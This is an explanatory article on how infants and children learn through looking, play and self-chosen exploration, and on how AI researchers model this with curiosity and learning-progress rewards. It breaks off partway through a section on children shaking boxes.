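# Developmental learning in children as a model for AI: play, exploration, self-chosen goals and the growth of concepts

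## What developmental learning is and why AI researchers study it

Developmental learning is how infants and young children gain knowledge and skill over months and years. Each new ability builds on earlier ones, and the child chooses much of what to look at, handle and try. Psychologists study this process for its own sake, while a smaller group of AI researchers treats it as a design to copy, under names such as developmental robotics and constructivist AI.

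Children learn a language and a commonsense understanding of places, objects and other people in their first six years, with very little explicit teaching, as the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke points out in *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024). For a long time, AI researchers did not know how to give machines the same common sense. Guerin (2011) traced the difficulty to representation in *Learning like a baby*, a survey of the field. Engineers who wrote common sense down by hand had to choose a format for it, and if they chose badly, the facts did not generalise and every special case needed its own entry. A program that worked out its own representations, as a baby seems to, might avoid this problem. Large language models have since learned a great deal of common sense from human writing, so this argument is no longer enough on its own to justify using children as a model for AI. But children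 still differ from these models in how much of their learning they direct themselves.

### Concepts and ontologies

A concept here means a mental or machine representation that groups things or events and supports predictions about new cases. A learner's ontology is all the kinds of things, properties and relations that the learner can represent.

A baby who has some notion that things can be hidden can predict that a toy behind a screen is still there. A cup can also hide a toy, but the concept of a container has more structure: an inside, an outside and a boundary between them. Infants constantly encounter this structure when they handle boxes, according to *The experiential basis of concepts* (2026). A baby who acquires the concept can represent a new kind of thing (container) and a new relation (inside). This expands her ontology, whereas learning that a particular cup is blue only adds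 a fact.

This growth can be piecemeal. Hespos and Baillargeon (2005), in *Décalage in infants' knowledge about occlusion and containment events*, showed infants a tall toy, hid it, and let them search. At 6 months, infants looked for it behind a tall screen rather than a short one, but when the choice was between a tall and a short container, only infants of 7.5 months favoured the tall one. The younger babies may well have already told containers from screens, but they lacked one of the predictions that make the concept of a container useful, that a short one can't hide a tall toy.

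### Piaget's account

AI researchers have taken much of their vocabulary for such changes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980). His unit of knowledge is the schema, which links a situation, an action and its expected result. In Guerin's example, a baby pulls a string to shake a rattle. The schema includes the sight and feel of the string, the grasp and pull, and the expectation of seeing and hearing the rattle move. A newborn has only a few reflex schemas, such as sucking or looking towards light. The infant generalises these, splits them and joins them into larger ones by repeating them in new situations.

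Johnston (2023), in *The Construction of Reality in an AI*, summarises the two processes of change. In assimilation, the child fits a new experience into a schema he already has. In accommodation, he alters the schema or makes a new one because the experience does not fit. A farm child who sees his first elephant and shouts "horsey" is assimilating. When his mother corrects him and he forms a schema for a second kind of large animal, he is accommodating. Piaget held that the misfit, which he called disequilibrium, drives the child to repair it.

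A circular reaction is an action that an infant repeats because of its effect. Between about 6 weeks and 4 months, she repeats actions that involve her own body, such as passing a hand in front of her face. From 4 to 8 months, she repeats actions that affect objects, such as working a light switch. After her first birthday, she starts to vary the action to see what changes.

Piaget placed all this in the sensorimotor stage, which runs from birth to about 2 years and includes the discovery that objects still exist when they are out of sight (object permanence). In the pre-operational stage, from 2 to 7, children use words, images and pretend play but do not yet reason with concrete logic. They gain that logic in the concrete operational stage, from 7 to 11, and develop abstract and scientific reasoning in the formal operational stage, from 11 on. The computer programs that researchers later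 built on Piaget's ideas deal mostly with the first two years.

In *Reconstructing constructivism* (2012), Gopnik and Wellman judged that three decades of experiments had overturned many of Piaget's empirical claims, and that he had given little detail about how children construct knowledge.

### What a baby starts with

Two later views fill the gap in different ways. Spelke argues that infants begin with at least six systems of core knowledge, one each for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. The object system represents things as solid and as moving along continuous paths. Spelke places these systems between perception and belief. They work automatically and unconsciously from birth and throughout life, and children use them to learn language and to form new concepts that cut across the six domains.

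Animals are an important part of Spelke's evidence because experimenters can control everything that a chick, for example, sees before the test. Newly hatched chicks show some of the same abilities with objects as human newborns. But Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that Spelke treats core knowledge as a product of evolution and so never explains how it develops in the individual.

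Gopnik and Wellman defend the other view, which psychologists call the "theory theory". It holds that a child's understanding of some part of the world resembles a scientific theory, made up of concepts and the causal relations between them. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* describes the understanding of other people this way, with concepts that include personality, goals and behaviour. Some of these things are invisible, and the child posits them to explain what she sees. When the evidence goes against a theory, she revises it.

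Gopnik and Wellman describe the revision with Bayes' rule, a formula for how far evidence E should change confidence in a hypothesis H:

$$P(H \mid E) \propto P(E \mid H)\,P(H)$$

Here P(H) is how probable the hypothesis seemed beforehand, and P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Their example is a traveller who wakes with a sore neck and suspects a blocked artery, a lumpy mattress or last night's lobster. A blocked artery might well cause the pain, but it is rare. Bad lobster is common enough but seldom hurts the neck. A lumpy mattress is both fairly common and fairly likely to cause a sore neck, so it is the most probable explanation. A child who reasons like this can shift her confidence gradually among several theories rather than accept or reject one outright. This would explain the intermediate ideas that children pass through between one broad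 theory and the next.

Spelke and Gopnik and Wellman all allow for innate knowledge, but they disagree about whether experience can change it. Gopnik and Wellman think that newborns may have innate theories, which evidence can revise even in infancy. Spelke thinks that the core systems stay in place and the child builds on top of them. An engineer who followed Piaget would give a machine some reflexes and a way to combine them. One who followed Spelke would build in systems for objects, agents and the other core domains, and one who followed Gopnik and Wellman would build in some initial theories and a procedure for revising them.

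### How researchers test babies

Infants cannot say what they know, so researchers most often measure how long they look at events. A researcher shows an infant one event repeatedly until her interest drops (habituation), then shows new events and times how long she looks at each. In the violation-of-expectation version, one new event is ordinary and the other breaks a rule that the infant may or may not know. For example, a ball might roll off a platform and hang in mid-air. If infants look longer at the floating ball, researchers infer that they expected it to fall. Hespos and Baillargeon first found the lag between screens and containers with this method, in *Infants' Knowledge About Occlusion and Containment Events*. Infants of 4.5 months looked longer when a tall object almost disappeared behind something too short to hide it, but not when the same object almost disappeared inside an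 equally short container.

The main weakness is that a long look can have more than one cause. Infants may stare at the floating ball because it breaks a rule of physics or just because it looks different from what came before. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months to separate the two. They measured the effect of unexpectedness as the extra time infants looked at the unexpected event compared with the expected one. They measured the effect of visual novelty as the extra time infants looked at the expected event, which also looked new, compared with the last habituation trial. Unexpectedness added 2.1 seconds and visual novelty added 1.7 seconds. Both effects are small, at 0.29 and 0.24 standard deviations, and their sizes do not differ significantly.

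The effects of visual novelty and unexpectedness seem to have separate sources. Visual novelty had a larger effect in studies that used full habituation, but full habituation made no difference to the effect of unexpectedness. Only the effect of unexpectedness shrank with age. This is decent evidence that infants' surprise is real on average, but it is less reassuring about any single experiment. One of two checks for publication bias also suggested that weak results on unexpected events may be missing from the literature.

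A single experiment can fail to distinguish a baby's response to an impossible event from its response to a new one. *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation* reports that infants who saw one object impossibly replaced by another looked at the stage no longer than infants who just saw something new. Infants may also prefer a familiar sight to a novel one under some conditions, and *ManyBabies 5*, a plan for a large study of that switch, describes the causes of these preferences as poorly understood. Paulus (2022) argues that the field should abandon violation-of-expectation studies. That seems too strong given the pooled result, but it is fair to ask for a second kind of evidence before crediting a baby with a concept.

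Researchers can also test what infants know by watching them reach and search, as they did with screens and containers. With children who can grasp, an experimenter can set out two toys and record which one the child takes and how long she plays with it. But while looking can credit infants with too much knowledge, actions can credit them with too little. *To have and to hold* describes infants of 3 to 4 months who look longer when a ball seems to pass through a solid barrier. It also describes older children who, when asked to find a ball that a barrier has stopped, keep opening the same door wherever the barrier stands. Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) point out that a searching child must remember the object while also planning and carrying out a movement, and that doing all of this at once may make her fail even when she knows where the object is.

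### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI closest to a baby's trial and error. For example, a robot hand might be near a string tied to a rattle. The state is the current situation, which here means where the hand, string and rattle are. An action is something the robot can do, such as close its fingers. The reward is a number that the system is trained to increase over time, perhaps 1 whenever the rattle sounds and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, often given an action. A single schema, in Piaget's sense, is a small piece of a world model. Some systems learn a world model and plan with it, and others learn only a policy.

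Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, define the aim as finding the policy with the highest average value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on up to the last step, T. The average runs over the ways things might turn out. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a rattle that sounds two steps from now is worth 0.81 of one that sounds at once.

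Reinforcement learning can find solutions that no person has thought of, but it often takes an enormous number of attempts and depends on a well-specified reward. The reward is a number that may come from outside, like the score in a game, or the system may compute it from its own learning, for instance from how novel a result is.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of raising a machine instead of programming it is as old as AI. Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a person in conversation. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that rate might finish the job in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it.

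Turing hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He expected the experimenter to build one child machine, try to teach it, then change the design and try again. This process would resemble evolution but be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can look for a remedy. Turing also left open the opposite design, with a complete system of logical inference built in from the start.

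Part of the education Turing proposed for a child machine would use rewards and punishments. Events shortly before a punishment signal would become less likely to recur, and events before a reward signal more likely. This is the basic idea of reinforcement learning. Turing noted that if these signals are all a pupil receives, the amount of information they carry can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The teacher therefore needs another channel, such as a language for giving orders. Turing had experimented with a child machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

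### How the leading systems of 2026 learn

The systems that came to lead the field were trained differently. Engineers first train a large neural network on a vast amount of human-made data, mostly text, by having it predict the next piece. This phase, called pretraining, gives the network far more information than rewards could. They then use reinforcement learning on tasks where they can score the result by whether code passes its tests, whether an answer is correct, or which reply a rater prefers. As of December 2026, the best of these systems prove conjectures that had been open for decades and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

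Dupoux and colleagues compare AI training to an assembly line, where engineers do work that a child does for herself. Engineers collect and filter the data, whereas an infant turns her head towards what interests her. Engineers also set the goals by writing the rewards, and choose the order of training, largely by trial and error. A toddler with a new toy may bang it about, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or imagine what the toy could do, and she switches between these on her own. In AI, these ways of learning mostly belong to separate methods, and engineers decide when to use each one.

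A model also stops learning once it is deployed. It can use information in the current conversation, but its parameters normally stay fixed until engineers train it again. Researchers disagree about whether a machine needs to do any of this for itself.

Neural networks can form concepts from their input during training, so engineers do not have to supply them. Johnston cites studies in which researchers looked inside trained networks and found units that correspond to recognisable features and concepts.

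## How infants choose what to watch, and learning progress as a reward

Infants of 8 months can't yet fetch much for themselves, but they can look at something or look away, which gives them some control over what they learn from. Psychologists have studied how infants use that control by showing them simple sequences and recording when they look away. AI researchers have worked on the closely related problem of how to reward a machine for exploring without drawing it to things it can never learn.

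### Middling surprise

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, tested 7- and 8-month-old infants. In their first experiment, 42 infants watched a patterned box open and close on a screen. There were 42 sequences of openings, each with a new box and a new object, such as a toy truck. The object was always there at the first opening. At later openings, it appeared with a probability the researchers had fixed for that sequence, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A sequence ended when an eye tracker showed that the infant had looked away for one second.

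To calculate how surprising each opening was, the researchers needed a stand-in for the infant's expectations. They used an ideal learner, a simple statistical model that counts what has happened so far and works out the probability p of each possible next event. The surprise of the event that then occurs is

$$-\log_2 p$$

measured in bits. A certain event has no surprise, the result of a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a one-in-eight event has 3 bits. The model starts as if it had already seen each outcome once, so it never rules anything out. After four openings that all reveal the truck, it gives the truck a probability of 5/6 and an empty box 1/6. Seeing the truck again would then carry 0.26 bits of surprise, and an empty box 2.58 bits.

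Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away when an event carried about 1.25 bits of information, which means it had a probability of roughly 0.42. In the second experiment, 30 infants watched objects pop up from three boxes, one object at a time, and their chance of looking away followed the same U-shaped curve.

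The second experiment provides better evidence than the first. In the first, each rise of one standard deviation in squared surprise multiplied the chance of looking away by only 1.05, and the result just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). In the second, the factor was 1.31, or 1.43 when the ideal-learner model also included which object had come just before. The analysis controlled for infants' tendency to look away more at some points in a sequence than at others, but not for differences between individual infants. The researchers also had to discard more than a fifth of trials because the eye tracker lost the infant's eyes.

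The curve may help explain why infants sometimes prefer a new sight and sometimes a familiar one. Infants should look longer at the more surprising of two sights when both are on the simple side of the curve, and at the less surprising one when both are on the complex side.

But a preference for moderate surprise isn't enough to guide learning. Each toss of a fair coin carries 1 bit of surprise, close to the level infants prefer, even when there is nothing left to learn about the coin. De Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, add that the right level of complexity probably varies between children and changes with experience, so a theory that simply names a best level is rather arbitrary. They also note that people are drawn to some new events that look very complex at first.

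### Information gain

Francesco Poli and colleagues (2020) therefore measured how much each event could teach an infant, as well as how surprising it was, in a study of 50 eight-month-olds. As De Boer and colleagues describe the task, a shape appeared in the centre of a screen, vanished, and reappeared in one of four locations. Each sequence had one most likely location, where the shape reappeared 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. A sequence lasted 15 trials unless the infant looked away for more than a second.

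Information gain is how much an observation reduces uncertainty among competing hypotheses. Poli and colleagues measured it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which captures how far an observation shifts a learner's probabilities:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} P_{\text{new}}(i)\,\log_2 \frac{P_{\text{new}}(i)}{P_{\text{old}}(i)}$$

Here P_old(i) is the probability that the learner gave to location i before the trial, and P_new(i) is the probability afterwards. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* sets out the updating rule for a task of the same kind. The rule again starts with one imaginary sighting of each outcome, so all four locations begin at 25%. If the shape first appears at the top left, that location rises to 40% and the others fall to 20% each.

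Now suppose the shape appears at the top left ten times in a row. The learner then gives that location a probability of 79% and each of the others 7%. The formulas give these values for what might happen next:

| Event | Surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, any location | 2.00 | 0.078 |
| Eleventh trial, top left again | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| Eleventh trial, another location | 3.81 | 0.034 |

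The late change of location is almost twice as surprising as the first trial but less than half as informative. A learner with ten consistent observations has good reason to change her mind only slightly after one exception. The Donders Institute's *How Infants are master learners* likewise notes that once an infant in the experiment is nearly certain where the shape usually goes, an unusual trial can surprise her without teaching her anything.

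Information gain predicted the infants' looking better than anything else the researchers measured. Infants looked for longer when they could learn more from a trial and tended to look away when the sequence no longer gave them new information. Surprise and predictability also mattered, but less. The infants moved their eyes faster when the shape went to its most likely location, which shows that they were learning the pattern.

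This is good evidence that infants leave a sequence once they have learned it, but weaker evidence that they give up on what they can't learn, because every sequence had a favoured location and none was pure noise. The information gain was also calculated for the ideal learner, and a real infant might learn more slowly or forget. Gal, in a doctoral thesis, came closer to measuring the infant's own learning. She gave 15-month-olds a task with a matching rule and found that their early progress predicted how long they stayed with it, but their score did not. Adults seem to choose in a similar way. Ten and colleagues (2021) let people choose freely among tasks, and the models that best fitted their choices included a term for learning progress, according to *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026).

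Pupil responses, like looking, track belief change. In *Seeing the Error in My "Bayes"*, children made explicit predictions, and their pupil responses to the outcome correlated with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures that change.

It is less clear whether seeking information makes a child learn more. De Boer and colleagues followed up 60 children at 3.5 years and found a link between their IQ scores and how closely their looking had followed information gain at 8 months. The researchers allowed for parents' education, but they changed the looking measure, the statistical model and the treatment of outliers after registering their plan, so the link is only suggestive. *No evidence for curiosity-driven information selection advantage in infants' novel word learning* compared infants of 20 to 23 months who used their gaze to choose what they would see next with infants who learned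 passively. The infants who chose were no better at learning new words.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

Learning progress is how fast a learner's errors are falling, or its success rising, on a given activity. The simplest way to measure it is to take the average error in one block of attempts and subtract the average error in the next:

$$LP = \bar{e}_{\text{earlier}} - \bar{e}_{\text{later}}$$

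Suppose a machine can watch a fixed pattern that it already knows, random noise, or a sequence that it is starting to work out:

| Activity | Error, first block | Error, second block | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Random noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Learnable sequence | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If the reward is the size of the error, the machine should watch the noise, which gives a reward of 0.50 in every block. Learning the sequence lowers the reward, because the error shrinks as the machine's predictions improve. If the reward is learning progress instead, the machine should choose the sequence, because watching either of the others earns no reward. Once it has mastered the sequence, progress there also drops to zero, so it has a reason to move on.

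Schmidhuber (1991) proposed this kind of reward early on, when he suggested that an artificial learner should earn reward for improvements in its predictions. Many later systems nonetheless used the error itself, which is easier to compute. Pathak and colleagues (2017) had a network predict what a game-playing agent would see after each action, and they rewarded the agent when the prediction was wrong. They knew that irrelevant detail could cause trouble: leaves blowing in the wind are hard to predict and make no difference to the agent. So they trained a second network to work out, from two successive images, which action the agent had taken. The system made its predictions only about features that were useful for this, and the leaves dropped out. With no points from the game at all, the agent got through about 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

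This filter removes noise unrelated to the agent's actions, but it can fail when the agent causes the noise. Burda, Pathak and others (2018) put a virtual television in a maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The picture depended on the agent's action, but practice could not make it predictable, so the prediction error stayed high. The television slowed the agent's progress towards the goal of the maze. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. De Boer and colleagues describe a natural version, in which a child who attended only to the most surprising events could get stuck watching where raindrops land.

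A reward for learning progress should solve the problem in principle, since the agent's error in predicting the television never falls for long. But to use this reward in a robot, researchers have to decide which experiences belong to the same activity.

### The robot on the play mat

The table above has three neatly separate activities, but a robot's experience is a continuous stream of sensor readings and movements. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) designed an algorithm that divides up this stream as it learns. It works as follows:

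1. The robot records its current sensor readings, the action it takes and the readings that follow.
2. The algorithm files each example in a region, which covers a range of situations and actions. At first, one region covers everything. When a region has collected enough examples, the algorithm cuts it in two, at the point that makes the results within each part most alike.
3. Each region has its own predictor, which learns from the examples filed there. After every action, the algorithm compares the prediction with the result and adds the error to that region's record.
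4. For each region, the algorithm subtracts the average recent error from the average error somewhat earlier. The difference is the region's learning progress, and it serves as the robot's reward.
5. To choose its next action, the robot considers a set of possible actions and finds the region that each belongs to. It usually takes the action whose region shows the most progress, but sometimes it acts at random, so that it can discover progress elsewhere.

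Suppose a robot moves a toy when it kicks to the left, but kicking to the right does nothing. While both kicks are in the same region, the predictor mixes two kinds of result. If the algorithm splits the region by direction, the robot can quickly learn that kicking right does nothing and then concentrate on kicking left. Each region groups similar experiences and supports predictions about new ones, so it is a crude sort of concept. But the algorithm can only split regions along dimensions the engineers have supplied, such as movement direction or a sensor reading, so it can't add a new kind of property to those the robot can represent.

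The researchers tried this on a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat. One toy was suitable for biting and another for hitting with a leg. The robot could turn its head, bite and hit, and nobody rewarded it for any of these. In a related version, it could also make sounds, and a second robot imitated them. proto.life's *curious robots will teach us about ourselves* (2017) describes a robot puppy trying out one limb and then the other before it turns its head and cries out.

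The robot's behaviour went through recognisable phases, beginning with unsystematic movement. Then it spent long periods on one kind of movement, whether or not there was a suitable object to use it on. Later, it directed its bites at the toy it could bite and its blows at the toy it could hit. The robot moved to harder activities as it stopped making progress on easier ones, although the engineers had not programmed this order. Desvaux and colleagues describe the pattern as a self-organised developmental sequence.

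Oudeyer and Smith (2016) suggest in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process* that if infants' own activities determine what they learn from, some regular stages of development might not need a separate genetic timetable. The play mat experiment supports this idea by showing that a single reward can produce ordered stages. But the engineers had already made the robot's world much easier to learn by giving it a handful of ready-made movements and a few sensors. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) has since used curiosity in a robot that learns language along with action.

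### Networks that leave when learning slows

Poli and colleagues returned to the question in 2026 with a larger group of infants and a computer model of what curiosity might do for them (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2026, *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*). They first tracked the eyes of 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months. The infants watched coloured shapes whose positions followed learnable patterns, according to the news site Infobae. When an infant's rate of learning fell below her own average, she tended to look away and find something else.

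The researchers then built this rule into thousands of artificial neural networks and trained them on 20 cognitive tasks. The most curious networks left a task when learning on it fell below a threshold, while the less curious ones switched tasks at random. All the networks mastered the training tasks, but the curious ones did better on new tasks, which suggests that they were better at recombining what they had learned.

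Poli and colleagues also gave each network a position in a virtual space modelled on the human brain, and penalised long connections because long nerve fibres in real brains take energy and material. The penalty alone did not produce a particularly complex structure. Networks that also had curiosity developed densely connected modules that were linked to each other, and the density of their connections rose and then fell. Connections in the human brain similarly grow rapidly in the first year and are pruned later. When the researchers compared each network's connections with a typical human growth curve, networks with both curiosity and efficient wiring matched an age of about 20, and those without the combination matched an age of about 9.

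Alireza Modirshanechi, a researcher in Göttingen, was not surprised that curiosity made learning more efficient, since it steers a learner away from tasks that are too easy or too hard. But he wanted to know whether the networks that switched tasks at random would develop the same structure if they trained for much longer. Poli thinks this is unlikely, because both groups did equally well on the training tasks and differed only in how flexibly they used what they had learned. The random switchers were therefore not behind on those tasks, but their structure could still have been changing, and testing that would require a longer run.

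The resemblance to the brain is also weak evidence about how babies develop because, as Bownds notes, a network can reproduce selected features of the brain without developing by the same algorithm. The better scores on new tasks matter more for AI, though random switching is a fairly weak baseline. A curiosity rule would be worth adopting for large models only if it beat the mix of data that engineers choose. Modirshanechi does not think that developers of large language models need to change their approach, given how well scaling has worked, but he sees a use for curiosity in models that ask what a person wants before writing a long answer.

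### Where progress is hard to measure

Learning progress is a small difference between two noisy averages, so it is much harder to estimate than error. In the earlier example, suppose error is the share of wrong guesses and each block has 10 guesses. By luck alone, the error on random noise will fall by 0.2 or more about one time in four, which looks like more progress than the true 0.15 on the learnable sequence. With 100 guesses in each block, the error on noise will fall by 0.15 or more only about one time in fifty. But the machine then needs 200 guesses to recognize noise, and it will be slower to notice when real progress starts or stops.

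Some worthwhile activities also show no progress at first. A child may fail many times before she improves, and until then her error stays flat, just as it would on random noise. A machine that avoids every activity with flat error will never practice these activities long enough to improve. Forgetting causes a different problem, because when skill at an old task declines, learning progress becomes negative and the machine avoids the task just when it needs practice. Designers can deal with this by making the machine return to a task after any large change in skill, up or down.

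The leaving rule in Poli's networks avoids part of the difficulty. To decide whether to stay, a network only has to estimate its progress on the current task and compare that with a threshold, so it doesn't need an up-to-date estimate for every other task. However, the network doesn't learn which task to go to next.

Researchers have also recently tried to remove noise before it affects the reward. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* combines curiosity with an information bottleneck, a method that compresses an agent's observations to keep only the relevant information. Compression can reduce distraction, but it depends on a good measure of relevance, and random events that the agent causes may still affect the reward, as the television did.

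Estimating progress separately for each activity becomes impractical when there are thousands of them, many of which the machine has never tried. Gaven and colleagues (2025) addressed this with MAGELLAN, a system that learns to predict its own progress. Desvaux and colleagues explain that it uses a large language model as a source of knowledge, tracks the agent's skills and potential for growth, and picks goals by their predicted learning progress. For example, an agent that is getting better at growing carrots might predict that it will improve at growing potatoes before it has planted any. This saves much trial and error if activities with similar descriptions are similarly difficult. When they aren't, the agent may wrongly reject a goal it could have learned, and it will not collect the evidence to correct the mistake unless it sometimes tries goals that look unpromising.

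## How children test explanations through play

Once an infant can grasp a toy, she can produce evidence herself instead of waiting for something to happen in front of her. Psychologists have studied how well children do this by giving them toys that behave strangely or ambiguously and recording what the children do next.

### Exploring an impossible object

Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants’ learning and exploration*, tested 110 infants aged 11 months in four experiments. In one, a toy car rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, where a wall blocked its way. When the experimenter removed the screen, some infants saw the car resting against the wall, and others saw it on the far side, as if it had passed through. Two other groups saw a toy pushed along a surface, where it either stayed or went over the edge and hung in mid-air. Each infant then had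 60 seconds to play with the toy they had just watched and a new one.

Infants who had seen an ordinary event explored the toy from that event and a new toy equally. Those who had seen an impossible event preferred the toy from the event, and they handled it in a way that fit what they had seen. Infants who saw the car seem to pass through the wall banged it more than they dropped it, while those who saw a toy seem to float did the reverse. They did not treat the new toy this way. But each group had only 10 infants, and the result for dropping narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

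Impossible events also helped infants learn. In another experiment, the researchers gave every infant 10 seconds to look at the outcome, then showed that the toy made a sound, such as a squeak. Infants learned to connect the sound with the toy after an impossible event but showed no sign of learning after an ordinary one. Infants did not learn when the experimenter taught them about a different toy straight after an impossible event, so general excitement can't explain the benefit.

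It is harder to show that the infants were testing an explanation. *Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* offers a simpler account: surprise makes infants act in more varied ways, and they gradually find out which actions are informative. That would explain why they explore more, but it less easily explains why they bang a toy after one event and drop it after another. Perhaps watching a toy that should fall simply makes them think of dropping it.

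Schulz (2020), in *Not playing by the rules*, describes an experiment by Perez and Feigenson in which infants again saw a toy appear to pass through a wall, but the experimenter then turned the wall to reveal a large opening. These infants handled the toy no more than infants who had seen an ordinary event. They had seen the same surprising outcome, so the explanation seems to have removed their reason to explore. This supports the hypothesis-testing account, although finding no difference in a small sample is never very strong evidence.

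Improbable events can also prompt infants to explore. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe work by Sim and Xu, who showed 13-month-olds two boxes of balls in many colours. An experimenter appeared to draw balls at random, but all the balls drawn from one box were the same colour. The infants later spent more time touching and reaching into that box.

### The two-lever box

In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) gave 64 preschoolers, aged nearly 5 on average, a toy that was ambiguous rather than surprising, a red box with two levers that made a duck and a straw puppet pop up from the middle. In one group, the child and the experimenter always pressed their levers at the same moment, so the child could not tell which lever raised which figure. Evidence is called confounded when possible causes always occur together like this. Children in three other groups also saw what each lever did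 alone. The experimenter then brought out a new yellow box and left the child with both boxes for a minute.

Children usually prefer a new toy, and two of the three groups that had seen the levers work separately played longer with the new yellow box. The third group divided its time equally between the two boxes. The children who had seen confounded evidence played longer with the old red box, and 12 of the 16 (75%) moved each lever separately at some point, compared with 31% to 50% in the other groups.

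Expected information gain makes it possible to work out which action would teach a child most. It measures how much an action should reduce uncertainty, on average, before the learner knows the result. If each hypothesis i has probability pᵢ, the learner's uncertainty in bits is

$$U = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the expected information gain of an action a is

$$EIG(a) = U_{\text{before}} - \sum_d P(d \mid a)\,U_{\text{after}}(d)$$

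where d stands for each possible result. Averaged over the possible results, this equals the Kullback-Leibler measure that Poli and colleagues applied to infants' looking.

Suppose a child considers four hypotheses about the red box and finds them equally likely:

| Hypothesis | Left lever alone | Both levers |
|---|---|---|
| Left raises the duck, right raises the puppet | Duck | Duck and puppet |
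| Left raises the puppet, right raises the duck | Puppet | Duck and puppet |
| Left raises both, right does nothing | Duck and puppet | Duck and puppet |
| Right raises both, left does nothing | Nothing | Duck and puppet |

Her uncertainty is 2 bits. If she presses the left lever alone, each hypothesis predicts a different result, so the outcome rules out all but one. Her uncertainty falls to zero, and she gains 2 bits of information. If she presses both levers, all four hypotheses predict the same result, so she gains 0 bits, however many times she does it.

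One press may not be enough with a fifth hypothesis, that neither figure moves unless both levers go down together. If all five are equally likely, the child starts with 2.32 bits of uncertainty, and pressing the left lever alone yields 1.92 bits of information on average. If nothing happens, two hypotheses remain, and she has to try the right lever to decide between them.

The formula also gives a reason to leave the red box. Once a child has seen each lever work alone, the child can learn nothing more from the red box under these hypotheses, but the yellow box is still unknown.

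### Isolating a cause

A child could prefer the ambiguous box without knowing how to investigate it. If she pulled the levers at random for long enough, she would probably move each one alone. In *Where science starts*, Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011) point out this weakness and test whether children choose informative actions.

Researchers showed 60 preschoolers a machine that lit up and played music when certain beads touched it. Some children saw four beads tried one at a time, and all four worked. The other children saw only two of the four work. Every child then saw two new pairs of beads. Both pairs set off the machine, but one could be pulled apart and the other was glued together.

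A child who thinks all beads work can expect to learn little by separating a pair that works. If she thinks only half of them work, there are three equally likely possibilities, which are that the first bead works, the second does, or both do. Testing one bead alone should then give her 0.92 bits of information, while putting the pair back on the machine gives her none. Among the children who had seen only some beads work, 19 of 40 pulled the pair apart and tested each bead, compared with 1 of the 20 who had seen every bead work.

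In a second experiment with 40 children, the researchers offered only the glued pair. The experimenter laid it flat so that both beads touched the machine. Nine of the 20 children who had seen only some beads work stood the pair on end and tried first one bead and then the other. Only one child in the comparison group did this. The researchers had not thought of this action until they saw children do it in a pilot study. In both experiments, the two groups tried a similar variety of actions overall, so livelier play does not explain the extra tests.

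Van Schijndel and colleagues (2015) had preschoolers use a machine that cast shadows of puppets. The size of a shadow depended on both the puppet's size and its distance from the light. Children performed more informative experiments after seeing evidence that contradicted their theory about shadow size than after seeing evidence that fitted it.

A machine could choose its actions by the same formula, but it would need a list of hypotheses and each one's prediction for every possible action. Cook and colleagues note that real science has a great many possible experiments, and nobody fully knows how the results would depend on the hypotheses. The children managed with the glued beads because they already believed that a bead has to touch the machine to affect it. This belief narrowed their search to a few useful actions, even though it was wrong. A hidden switch controlled the machine, and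 while it was on, anything that pressed on the platform would have worked.

### Harder questions take longer

Children also seem to judge how much evidence they will need. In *Children's exploratory play tracks the discriminability of hypotheses* (Siegel, Magid and colleagues, 2021), an experimenter shook two closed boxes, each with a shiny pencil inside. The children knew that one box held either a shiny pencil or an ordinary one, and that the other held either a shiny pencil or a small pillow. Both boxes made the same sound, but 13 of 16 children looked for the shiny pencil in the box that might have held the pillow. This was sensible because a pillow would have sounded different from a pencil.

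The researchers then let 96 children aged about 4 to 8 shake a box themselves and guess which of two numbers of marbles it held. They estimated how easy it is to tell l marbles from m marbles with

$$d' = \frac{|\log l - \log m|}{\sigma}$$

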